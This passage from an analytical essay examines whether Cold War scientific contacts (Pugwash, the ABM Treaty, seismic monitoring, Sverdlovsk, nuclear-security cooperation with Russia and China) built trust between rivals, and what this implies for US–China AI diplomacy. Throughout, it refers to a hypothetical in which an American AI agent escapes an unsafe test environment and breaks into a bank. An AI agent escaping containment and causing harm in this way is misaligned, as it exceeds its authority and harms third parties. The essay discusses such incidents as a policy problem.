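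British Pugwash quotes McNamara as later saying that the contact had laid the foundation for the Paris peace talks. Those talks began in May 1968. By then the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, had shaken American support for the war, and Johnson had cut back the bombing. Officials may have remembered what they learned in 1967 about the other side's terms, but Tet explains the timing of the talks much better than the earlier contact does.

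### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. After a few minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down in the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to launching anything.

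The scientists' message was true, early and official, and nobody in Moscow had a particular reason to disbelieve it, but it got lost inside the Russian government. The same could happen if an AI company warned a Chinese ministry of a risky test. If the test led to a break-in at a bank, the people tracing it might work for a different ministry and not know about the warning.

Russia held back, but not because of the notice. The radar data helped, and the good relations of the time probably did too. In terms of the earlier calculation, Yeltsin may have started with a high probability that Washington was benign, and so needed much less reassurance than a Soviet leader would have in 1962.

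### Other cases

Few other cases have decent evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet public figures happened to be meeting at Andover, Massachusetts, as part of a series called the Dartmouth Conference. Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who had started the series, later described how a Catholic priest used the meeting to find out whether both governments would welcome an appeal from Pope John XXIII. The Pope broadcast one on 25 October. The routine meeting proved useful in an emergency, but scientists played little part in it.

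Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, carried a different kind of message. He visited North Korea as a private citizen in January 2004. His hosts wanted Washington to know that they had made plutonium, and they handed him a jar of what they said was the metal. It was heavy, slightly warm and radioactive, as plutonium should be, though he told the US Senate that he could not be certain. In November 2010 they showed him a modern uranium enrichment plant. A diplomat could have reported North Korea's claims, but not judged them nearly as well. Hecker's hosts had an easier task than the American engineer in the bank example, because they wanted to prove that they had a dangerous capability, which can be shown with physical evidence, while an absence of hostile intent is much harder to show.

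The list is probably incomplete. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note that many of the papers historians need are still classified, and that the influence of informal contacts is hard to assess in any case. But secrecy hides failures as well as successes, and participants have had more reason to publicise the successes.

### Delivery, belief and restraint

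| Case | Did scientists deliver a message? | Did the other side believe it? | Did a government hold back as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Claimed, without a named messenger | No evidence | No evidence |
| Vietnam, 1967 | Yes, in both directions | Hanoi believed that it came from Johnson, but not that he meant it | Washington restricted bombing near Hanoi for some weeks |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | To the Russian government, but not to the radar crews | The crews never received it | No; Russia held back for other reasons |
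| North Korea, 2004 and 2010 | Yes | Largely | No, and Hecker's hosts had not asked for restraint |

People often confuse trusting that a message is authentic with trusting that its sender means it. In 1967, Bo had to judge both. Marcovich, Aubrac and Kissinger convinced him so thoroughly that the message came from President Johnson that he turned down a Soviet guarantor. But only Johnson could show that he meant it, and he had just sent the bombers. The restriction on bombing around Hanoi also partly backfired, because Washington had given it an end date and Bo took that as a threat.

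In a crisis over AI, colleagues who knew each other could probably help answer the first question, which would matter if someone were faking calls or messages from American officials. To answer the second, Beijing would look at what Washington was doing that night. None of these cases grew out of years of joint technical work. Ho Chi Minh had once been Aubrac's guest, and Hecker's hosts chose him for his expertise. Engineers who had tested models together might do better, but these cases give little reason to expect it.

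## Has trust among scientists led rival governments to hold back?

Scientists had only days or weeks to influence a government during a crisis, but they had years to work on the nuclear test ban of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two agreements that admirers of Pugwash most often credit to it. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) reproduces a 1972 report in which the Soviet scientist Mikhail Millionshchikov traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the convention banning biological weapons. But as Evangelista and colleagues note, he wrote the report to persuade the Soviet government to keep supporting the group he led.

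American accounts also rely heavily on people who took part. A funder paid the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, to review historians' work on Pugwash, and summarised the review in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. The summary calls the case for influence fairly strong, partly because people closely involved in the negotiations gave Pugwash direct credit for both treaties. It also warns that a literature review is not a detailed case study. The negotiators knew much that outsiders didn't, but they could not observe what would have happened without Pugwash.

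### The test ban

American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. In his 1989 article *Arms Control Physics*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel calls this the first technical cooperation between American and Soviet scientists in support of arms control. The scientists agreed on a network of seismic stations, some inside the countries that tested weapons, and on inspections at the sites of suspicious tremors. Their governments opened treaty negotiations at the end of October.

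As soon as the diplomats met, the American delegation presented new data suggesting that the network might need more stations. It also asked whether a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The Soviet side found it hard to believe that a government would change its position on something so important merely because of scientific findings. Scientists routinely revise their conclusions, but a rival that has just accepted the old ones may suspect a trick. The talks continued until May 1960, when they collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

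Scientists tried again at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could operate without foreign staff in a country that tested weapons. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, offering three of the stations and two or three inspections a year.

The offer still failed. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied this, and the United States was demanding at least eight, according to *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025). Khrushchev later complained to Norman Cousins that he had talked his ministers into accepting three inspections and then been made to look foolish. The misunderstanding, which arose in a private conversation,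 had left him less willing to compromise.

The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and the whole monitoring system that the scientists had spent five years working on. Von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty. In his account, politicians acted because the public was frightened of fallout, especially after a survey found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling had gathered thousands of scientists' signatures against testing, so scientists helped to frighten the public, but they did this at home and needed no trust from the other side. Andrei Sakharov, who had designed Soviet hydrogen bombs and had far better access to the leadership than most Pugwash members, begged Khrushchev to hold fewer large tests, but Khrushchev ignored him.

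Under the 1963 test ban treaty, the governments stopped the nuclear tests that their citizens could see and feared. They gave up little militarily and kept testing underground. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe the treaty as the first major formal arms control agreement of the Cold War, but one that addressed the nuclear arms race only in a very limited way. Scientists supplied some of the options, but there is little sign that trust among them led either government to choose one.

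### The argument against missile defence

The ABM Treaty is a better case, because the argument behind it is easier to trace from one country to the other. By 1964 American scientists had come to think that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous. The cheapest way to counter a defence is to build more missiles, so building one would speed up the arms race. It could also make a crisis worse. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100 incoming ones. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack. But if one side strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the other's warheads, the other has only 100 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first, and knows that the other does too.

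Soviet scientists were not receptive to limits on missile defence at first. The Soviet Union had already begun to put interceptors around Moscow, and its strategy still allowed for striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. The best-documented change of mind in *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's 1999 study drawing on Russian archives and interviews, is Millionshchikov's. He was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between. The main Pugwash conferences were too short to change people's minds, but they had introduced scientists who then met in smaller groups. The most important of these was a Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which Millionshchikov chaired with the American chemist Paul Doty and which lasted until 1975.

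Von Hippel states that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, helped persuade their government. There is little evidence of how they did it, and no historian has found a record of a conversation in which a scientist changed a leader's mind. But both men could reach the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the officials who handled arms control. In 1967 a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence in front of foreigners at a conference, which got the leadership's attention. Soviet officials also attended a meeting of the study group that December.

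If the scientists did persuade the leaders, it took a long time. In June 1967, three years after Millionshchikov changed his mind, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met President Johnson and Robert McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained why missile defences would drive the arms race, and Kosygin angrily rejected limiting them. The meeting also shows that Soviet leaders could hear the argument from an American official, without scientists.

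Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington, and the Soviet missile defense system was not working well. The United States had begun to build its own system, but von Hippel says Congress had turned against it, so President Nixon had to trade it away in 1972 to get limits on the Soviet one. American scientists had contributed to that opposition. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that the army planned to put 13 of its 17 interceptor sites near major cities, and that physicists from a laboratory outside Chicago supplied angry residents with facts and arguments.

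The evidence gets weaker at each step from the scientists' meetings to the treaty:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds | Two Americans saw Millionshchikov's views change during 1964 | Strong for him, thinner for others |
| The Soviet scientists would not have changed their minds anyway | They had few other chances to discuss the subject, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and thinking | Weak |
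| They passed the argument on to their leaders | They had access, and the leaders later used the argument, but perhaps only to suit American ears | Weak |
| The leaders would otherwise have refused the treaty | Depends on whether they still believed in the technology | About even |
| The scientists' friendships made the two governments trust each other | None | None |

The fourth row matters most. If Soviet engineers had already told Brezhnev that missile defence was hopeless, he gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty and would probably have signed it without the scientists' influence. If the engineers were still hopeful, as Evangelista believes, Brezhnev needed a reason to stop, and the scientists' argument is the best candidate. The surviving documents don't show which is true. It is reasonable to think the scientists made the treaty more likely, but not that they brought it about.

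The treaty held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It allowed each side only two interceptor sites, later reduced to one. But the Soviet stock of nuclear warheads kept growing fast after 1972, so the limits on defence did little to slow the race in offensive weapons.

Because Soviet scientists trusted the Americans in this case, they heard them out, and did so again when the first attempt didn't work. They could read the same argument in American journals, but those articles discussed American interests, and a Soviet reader could not ask about Soviet ones. In a private meeting, an American could explain why limits would be good for Moscow, and a Soviet colleague who knew him could judge whether he meant it. The Soviet scientists could then check the reasoning themselves, without having to believe anything about American intentions.

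### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The closest Cold War parallel to current proposals for AI began in August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, hoping the United States would do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and the old objection that the Soviet Union could hide small underground tests remained an obstacle to a complete ban.

Von Hippel had known Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, since 1983. At a meeting in Copenhagen in September 1985, Velikhov suggested to him that Moscow might let outsiders set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a similar idea, but the Soviet foreign ministry turned it down. A colleague advised him to try the Academy of Sciences instead. In April 1986 von Hippel accompanied a group of parliamentarians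 to see the Soviet foreign minister, who gave them a polite reply. They then went to see Velikhov, who began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of May the NRDC and the Academy had agreed to set up three stations around the main test site in each country.

American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan less than two months later. Von Hippel puts their first station 100 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site in one account and 200 in another. With no Soviet nuclear tests to record, they measured earthquakes and background noise, and in 1987 the two teams set off chemical explosions to see how the signals travelled. From this work they learned how small a test a seismic network inside the country could detect.

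The project did not cause the Soviet pause in testing, which had started a year earlier and ended in February 1987, and it did not persuade the Reagan administration to join. Von Hippel still thinks the project probably had more political impact than the pause, because it showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitors on its soil. The two governments signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which relied on inspections, later in 1987. Von Hippel helped to organise the project, so he is not a neutral judge. But letting American scientists in was a costly signal in Kydd's sense, one that a government planning to cheat would have been reluctant to send.

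The official experiment of 1988 dealt with the narrower problem of how to measure the size of an underground test. In 1974 the two countries had agreed to limit these tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified the treaty because they disagreed about the method of measurement. The Soviet Union wanted to use distant seismometers, while the United States wanted to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion.

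Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, *Y*, from the magnitude of the tremor, *m*, using the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where *a* depends on the rock. Tremors travel more easily through the rock under Semipalatinsk than through the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb registers about 0.35 higher on the magnitude scale at Semipalatinsk. If *b* is 0.75, using the Nevada figure for *a* would overestimate the yield of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 290-kiloton one. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the legal limit on yield, but many seismologists thought the administration had not corrected enough for the rock.

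In the Joint Verification Experiment, the Americans exploded a nuclear device at their test site in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets exploded one at theirs near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured both explosions with cables and seismic stations. The seismologists could then check their formula against the cable's independent measurement of the yield. In a 1990 protocol, each side accepted part of what the other wanted. Either could use cables or seismic stations inside the other's territory to measure tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. Both countries ratified the treaty that year.

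Gronlund credits von Hippel, Velikhov, Cochran and Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet space scientist, with proposing the experiment. She says it is no overstatement to call a few scientists responsible for ratification, but it probably is. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to Nevada in 1986 to see the cable method, so his officials already had a plan for demonstrating it. The scientists made it easier for Moscow to agree. Ratification added little restraint, because the limit was still 150 kilotons and both governments had said since 1976 that they would observe it. The experiment did remove a source of false accusations. This may be the most useful precedent in this history for AI, because two countries that test models differently could also mistake a difference in method for cheating.

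Soviet scientists had a larger effect on decisions Moscow could make alone. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down missiles from space. A committee under Velikhov calculated that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system much more cheaply than it could copy it. Von Hippel says the committee had almost no direct effect on the American debate but helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a Soviet equivalent. Contacts with American scientists had helped Gorbachev's advisers learn the subject, but holding back did not require them or Gorbachev to trust Reagan, since it saved the Soviet Union a great deal of money.

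### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972, the same year that Millionshchikov listed it among Pugwash's achievements. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Soviet biologists kept meeting foreign colleagues throughout. One of the most prominent, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had the kind of access to the leadership that Velikhov later had, and used it to persuade them to start a weapons programme based on the new genetics.

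In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals with a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies concluded that the facility had released spores into the air. According to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at the evidence. He was sceptical because much of it was second-hand and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a claim Meselson helped to discredit.

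Meselson pressed Soviet officials to let him visit Sverdlovsk. They refused, but in 1986 they let him meet four physicians in Moscow who had dealt with the outbreak, and in 1988 two of the physicians came to the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He kept asking to visit the city.

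He got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and members of his team returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team pieced the outbreak together from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a government list of 68 dead. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They knew where 66 of these 77 patients had lived and worked, and could place 60 of them in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

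Five of the victims had lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes next to the facility. The classes began on Monday 2 April. Between then and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the line only on that Monday. The team concluded that an anthrax aerosol had escaped from the facility that day. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

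The Soviet physicians had reported the number of deaths almost correctly but were wrong about the cause. The American agencies had identified the main cause, but thought tainted meat must have caused the later deaths because the outbreak lasted nearly two months. Meselson and colleagues found that the disease could take up to 43 days to appear, so a single release was enough to explain the later deaths too.

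Soviet officials would have blamed meat whether the cause was meat or a weapons plant, so by the earlier calculation the physicians' visit should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. The physicians may have believed the story themselves. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four Meselson had met in Moscow, later joined his team and co-wrote the 1994 paper. The contact did eventually help, but only after the Soviet Union, which had controlled the evidence, was gone. By then it was thirteen years too late to inform anyone's decisions.

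Meanwhile the Soviet Union had built an even bigger anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Wampler and Blanton give its estimated capacity as 300 tons of spores in 220 days. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from defectors. The first important one, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran an institute in Leningrad and defected in 1989 during a business trip to Paris. Foreign travel by scientists helped expose the programme by giving Pasechnik a chance to defect, which is not the benefit that advocates of exchange have in mind.

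### Why scientists sometimes mattered

Evangelista explains these differences mainly by how each state was organised. In the Soviet Union a few people at the top made the decisions, and they respected eminent scientists. Outsiders had difficulty getting their ideas heard, but once a scientist with access had persuaded the leader, little could stop an idea from being adopted. In the United States anyone could publish an argument and take it to Congress, but scientists had to compete with the weapons laboratories, the armed services and each other. After 1989 power in Moscow became more dispersed, and Evangelista finds that activists could promote their ideas more freely but had more trouble getting anyone to carry them out.

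This explains much about missile defence and the seismic stations. It explains less about biological weapons, where an eminent scientist also persuaded a closed leadership, but to build the weapons. We can judge from a state's structure how much influence its scientists are likely to have, but not how they will use it. That depends on what they want and on whether their leaders can gain something by agreeing. Brezhnev could accept limits on missile defence because the Americans accepted limits on theirs in return. He seems to have seen no such gain in giving up biological weapons, when he could sign the convention and keep them.

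Soviet state control of scientists mattered less when they made arguments than when they reported facts. Officials supervised the scientists who discussed missile defence, but that supervision had no bearing on whether their arguments were sound. The physicians who described the Sverdlovsk outbreak, however, asked Americans to accept facts that only the Soviet state could check. Instruments fall somewhere in between. A seismometer in Kazakhstan was useful because American seismologists ran it themselves.

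Scientists' influence also depended on their opponents at home. The American weapons laboratories argued for years that the Soviet Union could cheat on a complete test ban, and they had their own scientists to make the case. Unrelated events could interrupt cooperation too. In the early 1980s the Federation of American Scientists joined a partial boycott of Soviet colleagues, mainly because of Moscow's treatment of Sakharov. Scientists as well as governments may cut off contact when relations worsen.

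Some critics think the whole enterprise did harm. Kraft and colleagues describe a literature that presents Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Mark Kramer, the editor of the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, has a different objection. In a note introducing the journal's special issue on Pugwash, he criticised both the goal of a world without nuclear weapons and the organisations that pursued it. Evangelista and colleagues quote the phrase "deeply misguided" from that note. Kramer's criticism of Pugwash's aims does not count against Evangelista's account of its influence, though if the aims were bad, that influence would have made matters worse.

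The ABM case fits badly with the idea that Moscow was using the Western scientists, since the argument came from America and the Soviet side adopted it. Sverdlovsk fits that idea much better, because a respected American repeated a false Soviet explanation to the Senate, believing it for reasons that seemed sound to him. Evangelista is more convincing than the critics about how arguments spread, but the critics are right that a government can use honest scientists to spread a lie, and that friendship between scientists does little to prevent this.

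### When companies have the experts

Cold War physicists mostly worked for universities, academies or state laboratories, and governments owned the weapons. In AI, however, much of the expertise on the most capable models is inside companies. An American engineer who learned something alarming from a Chinese colleague would first have to convince a manager, who might be trying to release a product. Velikhov could take an idea to Gorbachev within days. The head of an AI company may be able to reach the White House as quickly, but will also be thinking about competitors and investors.

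Independent scientists are less able to assess AI systems than they were to assess the Star Wars missile defence programme in the 1980s. Velikhov's committee worked out how to defeat Star Wars from descriptions in American magazines and some simple physics. A university researcher cannot do the same with an unreleased model, because its weaknesses are unpublished and cannot be worked out from physics. Independent scientists could argue about AI in general, as the Americans did about missile defence, but would need a company's permission to say anything firm about a particular system.

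It is also unclear whether Chinese scientists have the influence that Soviet ones had. Evangelista asks whether China's nuclear experts have privileged access to the leadership, and whether the leaders could follow their advice if other parts of the security establishment objected. He adds that Americans and Soviets had few contacts outside government, which made the arms control scientists special, whereas Americans and Chinese have many more. A Chinese leader who wants to know what American engineers think can therefore ask many other people.

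Company experts have an advantage over the scientists who wanted to limit missile defences, who had to wait eight years. If an engineer persuades an employer that its test environments are unsafe, the company can fix them without a treaty or a Senate vote. Such fixes could prevent some accidents, but they would not help Beijing judge an accident that had already happened.

In the bank example, the engineer on the telephone would now answer to both the government and the company. The government might order a lie, as the Soviet government did over Sverdlovsk, and the company might want silence because of the lawsuits. But since admitting that its agent broke into a bank would expose the company to enormous claims, Beijing could reasonably give an admission more weight than a denial, unless it suspected that Washington had promised to cover the claims.

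## What did cooperation on nuclear safety build, and did it hold in emergencies?

Rivals can try to prevent each other's accidents as well as explain their own afterwards. If the agent had never escaped, Beijing would not have to judge an American admission. The United States has several times had to decide whether to help an adversary keep its nuclear weapons safe.

### Locks for an enemy's warheads

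A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to stop anyone without the code, such as a thief or a rogue officer, from arming it. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan, where Soviet officials could learn of it. Sharing the idea served Washington's own interests, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

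Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, explains in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why this kind of help is easy to give. A competent weapons engineer who hears that such a lock exists can design one without seeing the inside of an American warhead. More complex safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and find hard to write down. To pass it on, specialists have to meet often and discuss real equipment, which may reveal secrets about the weapons. Ding argues that such transfers need established working ties between the two sides' specialists, not just a government's wish to help.

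The United States refused China's request for help with PALs. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes a private visit to China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s by Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. Agnew's hosts asked for help with the technology, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy turned it down, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty bans helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and it classes China as a nuclear-weapon state. Hecker and his colleagues thought that by 1994 China might have got help with PALs from Russia.

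After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid for fences, detectors and training to protect Pakistan's arsenal, but *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Washington had decided against sharing permissive action links (PALs), the locks designed to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. If a Chinese AI company were offered American software for containing AI agents, it would probably have the same worry.

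These cases only partly support Ding. Washington turned China down for legal and political reasons before anyone had found out how much contact the work would need. With so few cases, all involving the same donor, it is hard to separate the effects of a technology's complexity from those of the politics around it. His argument seems stronger on how a government can provide help once it has decided to than on why it decides to help or refuse.

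Helping can also backfire, because a government with better locks may feel able to spread its weapons more widely or keep them closer to launch. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly warns that help with AI safety could also advance Chinese capabilities. It suggests that risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical work. It also concludes from the PAL case that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. McNaughton's speech did not depend on such a record, so this lesson fits the later work in Russia much better.

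### Los Alamos and Arzamas-16

The Soviet Union left behind thousands of nuclear weapons and enough material for tens of thousands more when it broke up in December 1991. The people looking after the material were soon earning very little. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the police, and many sites had no accurate inventory. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time, keeping his thefts within the small processing losses that the plant's accounts allowed for.

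The US Congress set aside about $400 million a year to help with the Soviet arsenal. This official programme made progress in destroying missiles and silos, but at first struggled with nuclear materials and the people who handled them. Another route opened in February 1992, when the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads, visited Arzamas-16. Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb in this secret city. Yuli Khariton, its 87-year-old scientific founder, told the visitors he had been waiting forty years for this.

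Some of the scientists had known of each other for decades. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among the American participants, Max Fowler recalls Alexander Pavlovskii, a Soviet physicist who used explosives to create enormous magnetic fields. Fowler first came across his name in 1965 but could not meet him until 1982. Meanwhile, the US Air Force had asked Los Alamos to copy one of Pavlovskii's generators from his published papers. When Pavlovskii attended a talk about the copy and asked awkward questions, Fowler admitted that the generator was based on his. Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans hadn't just ordered one. In 1989 he proposed a joint programme in writing, but Fowler had no way to accept. Other Americans met their Soviet counterparts, including Viktor Mikhailov, through the Joint Verification Experiment. Mikhailov later became Russia's minister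 of atomic energy and supported the laboratories' work.

The two sides began with physics experiments and moved on to securing nuclear material in 1994. Teams fitted doorways with monitors that detect plutonium and uranium, put seals on containers, and replaced paper ledgers with computer records. They also brought instruments that measure the material in a container without opening it, which would have made a theft like Smirnov's much harder to hide. Russian specialists built and installed much of the equipment, and each site that agreed to the work made it easier to approach the next.

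Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos, attributes much of this success to trust and personal friendship. The comparison with the official programme gives that claim some support, since the laboratories moved faster on the same problem, in the same years and under the same two governments. But the contracts between laboratories also let Russian scientists decide what the Americans saw, whereas the official programme came with American demands for access. The Russians also badly needed the money. Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* describes *Doomed to Cooperate*, the two-volume history that Hecker edited, as by far the most comprehensive collection of firsthand accounts, but those accounts come from people who gave years to the project and are likely to think well of it. Nobody knows how much material thieves would have taken without the programme.

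Cooperation on nuclear safety helped in at least one emergency. Russia's economy collapsed in August 1998, and at some nuclear sites guards went unpaid and left their posts to look for food. The American programme bought food, heaters and warm uniforms so that they would stay. People who already worked at the sites could say what was needed, and officials in Washington believed them. However, neither government suspected the other of causing the problem, so the episode is weak evidence on whether routine cooperation builds trust that lasts when rivals suspect each other.

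The cooperation shrank before it ended. Russia's security services made visits harder during the 2000s, and a broad legal agreement that had protected much of the work expired in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Department of Energy stopped most contacts between the laboratories. Late that year Russia told the United States that it no longer wanted American help at most of its sites, and in 2016 it suspended an agreement on joint nuclear research. The monitors and accounting methods stayed in Russia, but the Americans could no longer see whether anyone maintained them. Realists can point to how quickly the meetings stopped, and functionalists to the improvements that outlasted them. Neither the halt nor the improvements show that the friendships influenced what Russia did in Ukraine.

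### The programme with China

The contacts with Chinese weapons scientists also began with a friendship, between Yang Fujia, a physicist from Shanghai, and Ray Nix, an American who worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix later joined Los Alamos, which Yang visited with a delegation in 1978. For the next sixteen years Yang arranged visits in both directions, including trips by Americans to the Chinese test site. In May 1994 he handed the contacts over to Hu Side, the head of the academy that designs China's warheads. He advised Hecker that a scientist could deal with the academy directly, but an official would have to go through the military's commission in Beijing, with "no mixing".

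Hecker visited the academy with four colleagues that October and found his hosts candid, even about the killings at Tiananmen Square. He did not know that during the same week the academy exploded a nuclear device at its test site to try out the principles of a more advanced warhead. So the scientists could be open about many things and still keep quiet about the test, which Washington would most have wanted to know about.

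Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, as in Russia, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies, mostly worried about espionage, supervised it. By Hecker's account, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists as a result. The programme still held five large workshops in its first two years and, in June 1998, a week-long demonstration in Beijing of a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

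In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. Newspapers said the secrets had leaked from Los Alamos, though nobody has proved this. Beijing broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and Washington strongly discouraged attempts to renew it. A group of scholars at Stanford found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secret design information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work, but thought China had used the information to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel advised the government to assess the value of the scientific contacts before giving them up.

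Hecker and Hu trusted each other and had the support of a senior official on each side, but this was not enough to restart the cooperation. They met in January 2004, and both wanted to resume. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the Chinese weapons laboratories, asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American laboratories' parent agency, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian would not drop "beneficial", because many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report and concluded that their famous weapons scientists were copyists. Friends and even relatives of the scientists seemed to think so.

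Hecker's own argument can be used both for and against the view that the contact was worth its risks. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about the details of particular warheads than about how American laboratories train people and check computer models against experiments. The academy later rebuilt itself on similar lines. Hecker offers this as evidence against the claim of large-scale theft, but a critic could reply that learning how to run a weapons laboratory is worth more than a stolen drawing. China could have learned much of it from published work and from students returning from American universities. Its weapons institutes also began working with Russia's in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020. The United States lost one of its few views into the Chinese programme, which Hecker says went on to become competitive in most of the relevant technologies.

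Civilian cooperation recovered better. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security for radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security centre in Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Its staff teach people from across the Asia-Pacific how to detect intruders, test security equipment and stop smuggling.

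The centre is still in use, although the relations that produced it have not lasted. Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, writes that the two governments would find it exceedingly difficult to build something similar today. NTI says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held a Track II (unofficial) meeting at the centre, where experts discussed topics including AI in nuclear security. The building and the personal contacts are therefore still available, but officials are not using them to talk to each other. Hecker reports that similar meetings with officials present taught each side more about the other's terms and doctrines but did not change policy for long. He also briefed every American administration from George W.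 Bush's to Joe Biden's on his visits to North Korea, and admits that the briefings had little effect on what they did.

### After Chernobyl

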